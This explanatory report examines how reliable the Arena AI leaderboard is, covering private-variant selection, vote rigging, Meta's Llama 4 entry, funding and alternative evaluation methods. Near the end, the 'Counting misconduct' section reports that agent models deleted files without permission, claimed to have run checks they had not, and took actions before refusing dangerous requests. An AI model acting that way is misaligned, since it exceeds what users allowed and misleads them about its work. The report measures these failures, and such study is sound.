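Testing many variants raises the published score even if all of them are equally good. Suppose a lab tests 27 copies of one model whose true score is 1450. Each copy meets different voters and questions, so its measured score is off by a random amount. The typical size of that error is the standard error, here 10 points. If the lab publishes only the highest score,

expected excess = m(K) × standard error

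where K is the number of copies and m(K) is the average value of the largest of K random draws from a standard bell curve. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies the same formula to private testing on Arena. For 27 draws, m is almost exactly 2, so the best copy appears about 20 points too high, at 1470. A rival lab that entered a single model with a true score of 1460 would usually rank below it.

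The standard error shrinks as a model receives more votes. Gemini 4 Carbon has a margin of error of 10 points on 4,255 votes. If that is the usual 95% margin, its standard error is about 5 points, and a model with 1,000 votes would have a standard error of about 10 points.

| Equally good variants tested | Excess with about 1,000 votes each | Excess with about 4,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
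| 5 | 12 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 11 points |

The first few extra variants matter most, and ten produce about three quarters of the excess that 27 do. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated benchmark tests. When a developer chose its best attempt and reported the score from the same data, the score was 1.5 percentage points too high with three attempts and 4 points too high with 50. Comparing two developers' best scores therefore partly measures how many attempts each made.

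A milder version of the problem affects every leaderboard, even if each lab enters only one model. The model that comes first probably owes part of its score to luck. Economists call this the winner's curse, and *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) traces the idea to auctions for oil leases, where the company that most overestimates a field tends to win it. The same paper warns that correcting for this luck does not make the score a better measure of quality.

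#### When the variants really differ

A lab's variants are rarely identical, so choosing the best one captures some real differences as well as luck. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the voting error has the same standard deviation. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, and the top variant appears about 28 points above the average. Half of that lead is luck, so the variant should lose about 14 points when new voters judge it. The same regression to the mean pulls down a year's best stock pickers.

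The part it keeps reflects a real preference among voters, but not necessarily better quality. If the variants differ mainly in tone and length, the lab has found the combination that Arena's visitors like best.

Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena with Cohere's own models. They entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B under different codenames, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so luck can easily produce a 17-point gap. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097. Luck alone is unlikely to explain that gap, though it is only just large enough to say so. Publishing only the better version would have moved Cohere past nine other models.

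The audit shows that Meta had the opportunity to gain from its 27 variants, but not how much it gained. Singh and colleagues could not see the variants' scores and do not know how Meta chose among them.

### Unequal access to battles

Private variants also give a lab more data. When a model takes part in a battle, its developer usually receives the user's question, because Arena sends it to the developer's servers to get an answer. Cohere received 5.9% of Arena's questions when it had one variant on the site and 19.4% when it had three.

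Arena also shows some models far more often than others. Individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from the start-up Reka took part in more than 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that from January 2024 to March 2025, OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google received 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models, whose developers also publish how they made them, received 8.9%.

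Models also disappear from battles. Arena listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing. This affected closed models (80%) slightly less than open ones (88% to 89%). The larger problem is that a retired model's score still depends on the questions people asked when it was active. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a retired model that was good at Russian would have missed many of the battles that suited it.

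To measure how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained the same small model three times, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. They tested each version on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then to 49.9%. The paper's summary highlights the overall increase, which is 112% in relative terms. On the general exam MMLU, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data did not make the model more knowledgeable.

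### Arena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed six of the paper's claims, some of them correctly, and defended its practice of showing leading models more often.

LMArena's best point concerns the size of the gain from private testing. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 in another. Both figures come from a simulation that drew scores from a bell curve, and LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the curve's width arbitrarily. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, several times the error in a score based on 3,000 votes. LMArena ran its own simulation with the Bradley–Terry model and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The formula above gives a similar figure of about 14.

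However, LMArena simulated identical submissions, as it explains in *Feedback on Figure 7*, so its 11 points are the gain from luck alone. Variants that differ could gain more, as Cohere's two larger models suggest. LMArena does not count this extra gain as a distortion. It argues that any gain beyond luck must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. This argument holds if "better" means more popular with Arena's visitors.

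LMArena also said that the scores of Cohere's identical copies were within each other's margins of error. This is correct, but a lab that picks the higher-scoring copy still gets a score that is too high on average.

The disagreement over open models is mostly about definitions. LMArena put open models' share of battles at 40.9% and accused the researchers of reporting only 8.8%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the researchers' total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

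In response to the charge of favouritism, LMArena said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It said it had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It also denied having an unstated policy, because it had published its rules in March 2024. The version of those rules from LMSYS (2024) describes anonymous tests of unreleased models, with results going only to the developer, but it describes testing one model and never mentions testing several variants of it at once. A small lab could have read the rules without realising what larger labs were doing. Singh and colleagues say they learned of the practice only by asking LMArena about something else.

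LMArena rejected the 112% figure because Arena-Hard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge and no human votes. The objection is sound, because Singh and colleagues did not test whether human voters would respond the same way. Taken literally, the change in win rate would be worth about 200 rating points. The experiment does show that training on Arena's data can help a model answer Arena's kind of question better without making it more capable in general. In RSI Arena, too, feedback from human voters raised the assistants' ratings but barely changed their benchmark scores.

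LMArena said it shows the best models in more battles than others because visitors enjoy using them. Extra battles do not in themselves raise a model's score, but they give its developer more data. LMArena did not address this in its explanation.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, thought Arena's first responses had missed the main issue. Arena stressed that it published a score only for the model a lab released. But a lab that sees every variant's score before the release can choose the highest-scoring one, and nobody outside learns how the others did. Willison wanted a footnote beside the top model giving the number of variants tested and their scores.

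### What fresh votes can correct

LMArena's main defence was that the excess disappears as new people vote. For the part due to luck, this is true, but it takes time if Arena keeps the old votes. Votes from before and after the release then count roughly in proportion to their number:

remaining excess = original excess × old votes / (old votes + fresh votes)

On LMArena's own figures of 11 points and 3,000 votes, another 2,000 votes would reduce the excess from luck to nearly 7 points, and another 27,000 would reduce it to about 1. If Arena counted only votes cast after the release, the excess would disappear at once, but the score would be less precise until enough of those votes came in. Arena does not specify in its published policies which method it uses.

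Labs advertise their ranks on launch day, when the excess is largest. In May 2025, LMArena (2025) therefore promised to mark a score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the lab had tested more than ten variants in parallel. That threshold was too high, since testing ten variants already produces most of the effect. By April 2026, Arena had extended the warning, now called "preliminary", to every model it had tested anonymously before release. The new rule requires "enough" fresh votes but no longer gives a number.

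A lab can select a lucky score without preparing its models for the questions. The copies in the example above learn nothing from the questions, and the best still appears 20 points too high. LMArena therefore made a weaker argument in its 2025 post to users, where it said that about 70% of each month's questions are new, so no model can prepare for them "no matter how many variants or evaluations are run".

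### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

If a lab tunes a model to voters' tastes, collecting new votes does not remove the model's advantage, because new voters like it too. In April 2025 Meta went further and entered one version of a model on the leaderboard but released another.

Meta launched Llama 4 that month and entered a version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental on Arena. It ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled this version experimental, but many people assumed it was the model they could download. They found that the public version lacked the lively, emoji-filled style of the one on Arena.

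Arena said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, that Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for people to inspect and added the downloadable version to the site so it would get its own score.

The battles could not show which part of the model's style won votes. The emoji, which critics noticed first, were probably not why the model was popular, since they had almost no effect in LMArena's later analysis of tone.

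The episode raises two separate complaints, that Meta designed a model to please voters and that people could not download the model voters had judged. LMArena accepts the first practice. It wrote in its post to users that helping models suit the preferences of millions of people is "a positive thing", and The Decoder reports that LMArena let each lab decide the number of variants. Withholding the model that voters judged makes the score misleading even as a measure of popularity, because the score describes a product that people cannot get.

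Arena's 2024 rules limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use, but did not require labs to confirm that the released model was the one voters had judged. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires this confirmation in writing from any lab that wants a score before a model's public launch. The lab must also promise publicly to release the model within two weeks and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days. If the released version differs from the one voters judged, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

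These rules prevent a repeat of the switch, as long as Arena can detect a difference, but they do not limit tuning. A lab can still test 27 tones of voice, choose the most popular and release exactly that model. In April 2026, developers could also choose a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) for the public model that Arena tested. The version of the rules current in October no longer includes that permission.

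### Dishonest votes

Arena depends on visitors voting for the answer they think is better. Someone could instead vote to promote a model or harm a competitor. Because a few influential votes can change which model ranks first, researchers have tried to estimate how many false votes it would take to change a model's rank.

In January 2025, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, a study done with Arena's developers, estimated that changing the leaderboard would take roughly a thousand votes if the site had no bot protection or other defences. The same month, Min, Pang and colleagues found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank. They used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, so the false votes would have been well under 0.1% of the total. *Text-to-Image Models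 Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) cites a study by Zhao and colleagues in which making 10% of the votes hostile or careless moved a model by up to five places.

Both January studies were simulations, so they didn't corrupt the real leaderboard, but they also didn't test the live site's security. They show how sensitive the ranking calculation is to false votes, not how often people cast them. Outsiders can't easily measure how often this happens because Arena removes suspicious votes before it releases data, which is why Singh and colleagues left the question out of their audit.

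When the researchers worked with Arena, the site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. They proposed adding user accounts and more checks that visitors were human, and concluded that the defences together made an attack substantially more expensive. By May 2025 LMArena was checking for bots at every chat and vote, limiting daily votes from each internet address and delaying leaderboard updates so that staff could investigate problems. It planned to add optional accounts and more statistical tests.

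Min and colleagues were less confident. They tried several defences and concluded that Arena needed stronger ones. The two judgments are compatible, since a measure can make cheating harder without deterring someone with a lot to gain. Stronger defences also have drawbacks, because anything that makes voting harder will put off honest visitors, and a small group of registered users may be less representative than the public.

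Arena can also limit the damage by changing how it reports results. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) suggests cautious reporting, delayed updates and collecting more votes where a ranking is fragile. A false vote affects a new model's score more than the score of a model with tens of thousands of votes. Waiting for more votes before publishing a new model's score therefore helps against both dishonest votes and lucky variants, although labs and visitors want results on launch day.

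### Who pays for the leaderboard

In 2024 Arena relied on donations of money and computing credits, which LMSYS told users came with "no strings attached". Two years later it was a company selling evaluations to some of the labs it ranks.

In September 2025 Arena launched AI Evaluations, a service that gives labs and other businesses a detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's users. In June 2026 Angelopoulos, the chief executive, announced that annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had passed $100 million. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he acknowledged this income depends on customers' usage and is not recurring.

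Reuters reported in January 2026 that Arena had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. On 8 October the company announced another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

Business analysts at Sacra say Arena's revenue grows with the number of evaluation campaigns, battles, votes and prompts that a customer runs. If these campaigns include private variants, Arena earns more when labs test more of them. A strict limit, such as the one of about three at a time that Singh and colleagues suggested, would then cost it money. Arena also has a reason to avoid offending its largest customers, which include labs whose models compete for first place.

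None of this shows that Arena has changed a score to please anyone. It has a strong reason not to, since labs pay for its evaluations partly because the public trusts its leaderboard, and favouring one lab would anger the others. Arena is more likely to choose lenient rules where the right answer is debatable, such as how many variants to allow or what to disclose about them.

The company says it is independent. When LMArena announced its first funding as a company in 2025, it promised that the site would "always be a neutral, open, community-driven space". In June 2026, Angelopoulos thanked voters for sustaining "a free and independent platform", and in October Arena argued that the world needs a neutral third party to test how AI behaves in real use.

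The table compares the 2024 and 2025 rules with those in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in late October 2026.

| | May 2024 | May 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several private variants at once | Not mentioned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Warning on scores from private tests | None | With more than 10 variants, until 2,000 fresh votes | Always, until "enough" fresh votes |
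| Written confirmation that the tested and released models match | Not required | Not required | Required for a score before public launch |
| Votes released to the public | 20%, periodically | All votes behind the public leaderboard, from July 2025 | "Portions" of the data, periodically |
| Public list of retired models | Not promised | From June 2025 | Yes |

Most of the changes since 2024 are improvements, and some directly address Singh and colleagues' criticisms, but the commitment to release data has weakened. In May 2025 LMArena promised to publish every vote behind the public leaderboard so that anyone could reproduce it, whereas its 2026 policies commit it to releasing only part of the data. Outsiders can check Arena's method on the votes it releases, but they can check a current ranking only if those votes include all the ones behind it.

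The October policy also allows a lot of private testing. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it keeps testing it and publishes the score. A lab can withdraw a private variant at any time, and the variant's score stays private. Arena still does not commit to publishing how many variants a lab tried, which readers would need to know to judge how much of a launch-day lead might be luck.

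## Choosing other voters, questions and outcomes

Limits on private testing and false votes protect Arena's vote count, while style control and the factuality weight adjust the result afterwards. All these corrections still depend on the same visitors picking the answer they prefer. A leaderboard can also change what it collects by recruiting different voters, asking them different questions, or recording what happens when people use a model's work.

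### Experts and balanced panels

Expert voters should help most with errors that other people miss, because experts are more likely to be able to check the facts. Surge AI built its Antidote leaderboard on this principle, and has experts read and grade answers to real prompts. The company sells human evaluation, so it gains if labs lose faith in Arena's "two-second votes".

Arena's own expert ranking selects expert questions rather than expert voters. Arena (2026) compares models on "expert" and "general" prompts, and the person who wrote the prompt casts the vote. Someone who asks a specialist question probably knows the field better than the average visitor, but an anonymous vote doesn't show that the voter is an expert.

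Using experts as voters may also change a ranking less than their knowledge suggests. VisionArena's doctoral students ranked models much as ordinary users did, and MedArena's clinicians did not vote on accuracy alone. Because experts are scarce, rankings based on their votes have much wider margins of error.

A panel can be representative instead of expert. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, designed its HUMAINE leaderboard around participants from a range of demographic groups. The usual way to balance such a panel is to weight each group by its share of the population:

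weighted win rate = sum of (group's share of the population × win rate in that group)

Suppose that voters under 40 choose model A over model B 60% of the time and older voters do so 45% of the time. If four fifths of a website's visitors are under 40, A wins 57% of the votes and leads by 49 rating points. If the votes are weighted to match a population in which the two groups are equally large, A's share falls to 52.5% and its lead to 17 points.

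Balancing therefore corrects for who votes, but it can't correct an error that every group overlooks. If younger and older voters both give a polished wrong answer 55% of their votes, that answer gets 55% under any weighting of the two groups. Choosing educated voters doesn't necessarily solve the problem either, since the mostly college-educated voters on Scale AI's SEAL Showdown also favoured long answers.

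### Letting readers choose the weights

A ranking also depends on what people ask. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models, cast between April and July 2025, into 400 topics grouped under 53 categories. Programming and software development made up about 30% of the questions. More than 1,000 were greetings such as "hi there". The answers to these often barely differed, yet users picked a winner 79% of the time. A greeting gives the models no facts to get wrong, so any real preference in those votes must be about manner.

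The researchers built a tool that lets readers choose the kinds of question that matter to them, weight each one and see how the ranking changes. An invented example shows how much the weights can affect the ranking.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wins on programming questions | 60% | 50% |
| Wins on health questions | 45% | 55% |
| Average with programming at 80% and health at 20% | 57% | 51% |
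| Average with programming at 20% and health at 80% | 48% | 54% |

A hospital and a software company can both read the same votes correctly and choose different models. Arena's overall score gives them both the same ranking, which depends largely on what its visitors happened to ask.

Ranking models within a single category or topic is less precise because it uses fewer votes. If the votes were spread evenly, each of the 53 categories would contain about 2,560. Each model would have roughly 97 battles in each category, giving its win rate there a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Within one of the 400 topics, it would have about 13 battles and a margin of 27 points. A reader who keeps adjusting the weights until a favourite comes first may just be finding noise.

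Ten practitioners tried the tool, and Jung, Lee and colleagues concluded that it can help people read leaderboards more critically. A study that small can't show whether the tool would help people choose better models. Changing the weights also doesn't change the votes. If a confident but wrong answer won the vote on a health question, that win counts for more when a reader gives health more weight.

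### Asking voters for their reasons

A leaderboard could have voters rate correctness, clarity and usefulness separately instead of choosing one overall preference. A model that scored high on clarity and low on correctness would then be easy to spot. But people may base every rating on one general impression, as the crowd workers who rated summaries seem to have done.

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tried a lighter version of this on completed data-science work. A user uploads a dataset and describes a task, such as finding what drives house prices. Two AI agents each write code, analyse the data and produce a report, often with charts and tables. The user picks the better analysis without knowing which models were used, and can tick one or more reasons. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models and gave reasons for 1,751 of those votes.

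| Reason for the vote | Share of votes with reasons | Highest-rated model among those votes |
|---|---|---|
| More complete | 60.9% | Claude Opus 5 |
| More accurate | 48.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Better charts | 31.8% | Claude Opus 5 |
| Better report | 23.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Better code | 18.2% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Faster | 11.1% | Claude Opus 4.8 |

Claude Opus 5 led the overall ranking by 133 points, but GPT-5.6 Sol did best among votes where users gave accuracy as the reason. A single score would hide this difference. The reasons are still less informative than separate ratings, because they describe only the winner. A user who preferred one report for its charts but thought the other was more accurate could not record the second opinion. "More accurate" is also the user's impression, which nobody checked.

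#### What the preferred reports had in common

Sun and colleagues also measured nine features of each analysis, including its running time, word count and number of figures, and added them to the Bradley–Terry formula, much as style control does. With the models and the other features held equal, a lead of one standard deviation in the number of figures raised the odds of winning by 68%, compared with 59% for running time and 58% for tables. Between otherwise evenly matched analyses, each of these leads gives a win rate of 61% to 63%. Extra words had no clear effect once the formula included everything else.

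These features are hard to sort into quality and likeability. A longer run may mean that the agent tested more explanations. A chart can reveal a pattern that readers would miss in a paragraph, but it can also make a weak analysis look thorough. Sun and colleagues point out that counting features does not measure whether the analysis is correct.

Three AI models also judged 500 of the pairs, to measure correctness more closely. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of those pairs, or 40.5%, while each judge chose it in 25 to 29. This is weak evidence that people prefer good charts to good statistics. With only 37 pairs, the users' true rate could plausibly be from 26% to 57%. The AI judges also decided which report was more correct, so they were bound to look better on that measure.

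The 500 pairs also differed from the rest. Users preferred the report with more pages in 68.9% of them, compared with 50.4% across all the votes, a gap far too large to be due to chance. So the reported differences between human and AI judges may not hold for the whole collection.

### Judging what happens to the work

Since June 2026, Agent Arena has ranked models without asking anyone to compare two answers. People give an AI agent a real job, such as fixing a program or preparing a spreadsheet, and Arena randomly chooses the main model that runs the agent. Arena then checks the record of the session for signs of success or failure. The first version of the ranking averaged five of these signs.

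| Signal | What Arena records | Where the verdict comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task | The user |
| Praise or complaint | Whether praise outnumbers complaints in the user's messages | The user |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it | The user |
| Bash recovery | How many further commands the agent needs after one of its commands fails | The computer |
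| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | The computer |

Arena calls the method causal because of the random choice. If users picked their own models, experienced programmers might give one model all the hard jobs, and it would look worse than it was. Random assignment gives every model a similar mix of people and jobs, so a lasting difference in results should come from the model. For each signal, Arena estimates

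effect of a model = average result with that model − average result with a model drawn at random

Suppose three models succeed at 70%, 60% and 50% of their tasks. A randomly drawn model succeeds at 60% on average, so the models' effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. If Arena gave the best model half of the sessions and the others a quarter each, the plain average would be 62.5%, and all three effects would be 2.5 points too low. Arena therefore weights the sessions to restore the intended baseline, and it also gives more weight to recent sessions.

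Arena combined the effects into a figure called net improvement. On 13 August, it listed Claude Opus 5 at +12.19% and GPT-5.6 Sol at +10.86%. Because the figure averages several signals, it does not mean Claude Opus 5 completed 12% more tasks.

On 18 November Arena replaced this display with an index. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November and based on more than a million sessions, puts Claude Fable 5.2 first by 107 points. On task completion alone it is second, 8 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, so its overall lead must come from the other signals, praise, steerability and reliability with commands. A typical task also cost $33.11 with Fable 5.2 and $8.38 with Sonnet 5.5, so a buyer who cares only about finished tasks has little reason to follow the overall ranking.

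A completed job is better evidence than a first impression, since a user who runs a program soon learns whether it works. Luck also matters less over a million sessions than in one year of an analyst's stock picks. But three of the original five signals record users' reactions, and a user who doesn't notice a wrong figure in a spreadsheet may still click "approve". Feedback is also voluntary. Random assignment makes the models' users comparable at the start of a session, but those who leave feedback may not be, because a friendly model may draw more thanks for the same work.

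A better test is to have someone use the finished product. In November, Arena reported on AI agents that judge an application by operating it. Training a model only on their verdicts raised its score by 50 Arena points, which suggests that when people can try applications, they tend to vote for the ones that work better.

#### Counting misconduct

Arena introduced the Alignment Index on 8 October. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), it measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion, which users may never notice. The first release compared 27 models over 90,000 real agent sessions. Arena found that models were improving from one generation to the next, with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the best. It also found that even leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not.

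This fills a gap in the factuality audit, which cannot verify that an agent ran the tests it reports. The session record shows what the agent did, so a false report can count against a model even when the user believes it. But an agent can behave honestly and still get the analysis wrong, and an agent that attempts very little has few chances to misbehave, so a buyer needs to read the index alongside a measure of completed work.

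Records of actions can also show what a final message leaves out. Arena's first agent safety ranking, published on 3 December, tested 15 open-weight models on dangerous requests, and the models complied in about 15% of runs. According to ifeng's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), in 29.5% of cases a model refused only after taking some action. Someone who read only the refusal would have thought the model was safe.

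### A judge trained on votes

Collecting votes takes days, so labs and leaderboard operators would like a program to replace the voters. General-purpose AI models are imperfect substitutes. The three AI judges in DSArena agreed with users on about two thirds of the pairs, and their rankings of the 12 models correlated with the users' ranking at 0.46 to 0.64. Arena's AutoEval, launched on 30 July 2026, instead uses a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes. Arena says AutoEval predicts people's choices 8% to 10% more accurately than leading general-purpose models.

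To score a new model, Arena samples questions and answers from real battles and has the new model answer the same questions. The reward model scores each answer, and Arena converts the difference between two scores into fractions of a vote, using the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.8, A gets 0.60 of a vote and B gets 0.40. Arena combines these fractions with real votes on other models and calculates the ranking as usual. The result is ready in under an hour. Arena labels it "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

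Calibration here means matching the reward model's predictions to human votes, not to established facts. To test this, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The resulting ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. For pairs of models more than 10 points apart, AutoEval favored the one with the higher live score over 90% of the time, and for pairs more than 15 points apart, it always did.

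That is impressive evidence that AutoEval predicts votes, but it does not show whether the votes were right. If voters prefer a polished wrong answer to a correct one by 55% to 45%, a perfectly calibrated reward model would give the correct answer 0.45 of a vote, and the wrong answer would still win. AutoEval removes the wait for votes and some of the noise, but it reproduces the voters' shared tastes.

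It could even strengthen the influence of those tastes. Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool before live testing. A lab that did this could compare many more private variants than it could test with voters, so it could still select the most likeable one even if live tests were limited.

*AutoEval Done Right*, a paper on a general method, shows how a small set of human judgments can correct an automatic judge. In its simplest form,

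corrected rate = judge's rate on all cases + (human rate − judge's rate) on the cases that people also judged

Suppose an AI judge picks model A in 62% of 10,000 battles. People also judge 500 of those battles and pick A in 56%, while the AI judge picks it in 61% of the same 500. The corrected rate is 62 + (56 − 61), or 57%. The method moves the AI judge's score towards whatever the human judgments measure. The result is a better estimate of popularity if those judgments are ordinary votes, or an estimate of correctness if they are verdicts from specialists who looked up the facts.

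### A clinic's choice

A clinic might want one model for three jobs: drafting letters to patients, summarising referral notes and answering staff questions about drugs. Staff can judge a letter by reading it. They can check a summary against the notes, though this takes time. They ask about drugs because they don't know the answer, so they often can't judge the model's response without looking it up.

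Public rankings can help the clinic draw up a shortlist. Jung, Lee and colleagues have categories for health and wellness and for medical and clinical analysis, which the clinic could give more weight. For the drug questions, it should start with tests that have medical content. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists two, HealthBench Professional and a test of reasoning over long medical texts. Then the clinic should try the shortlisted models on its own past cases, with the models' names hidden.

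For the letters, staff compare 100 pairs and vote, as on Arena. For the summaries, a clinician lists the important facts in each set of notes before reading what the models wrote, to avoid overlooking omissions in a fluent summary. For the drug questions, a pharmacist checks every claim against a reference and marks errors that could hurt someone. The results below are invented.

| Evidence | Model A | Model B | How much it should count |
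|---|---|---|---|
| Arena text score | 1510 | 1490 | Little, once the clinic has its own results |
| Letters that staff preferred, out of 100 pairs | 60 | 40 | A lot, for letters |
| Summaries missing an important fact, out of 200 | 8 | 6 | A lot, but the gap could easily be chance |
| Drug answers with a dangerous error, out of 200 | 12 | 3 | Most of all |

If the clinic can use two models, it should write letters with A and answer drug questions with B. If it can afford only one, B is the better choice, even though A is ahead on Arena and staff like its letters more. Someone reads each letter before it goes out and can fix a clumsy sentence, but a nurse who acts on a wrong drug answer may never learn of the mistake. The test results suggest that, at 100 drug questions a week, A would give about six dangerous answers and B one or two.

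One or two a week is still too many for staff to rely on B without checking its answers. Even a model with no dangerous errors in 200 answers could have a true rate as high as about 1.5%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of cases. Staff should therefore confirm drug answers in a trusted reference, whichever model the clinic buys.
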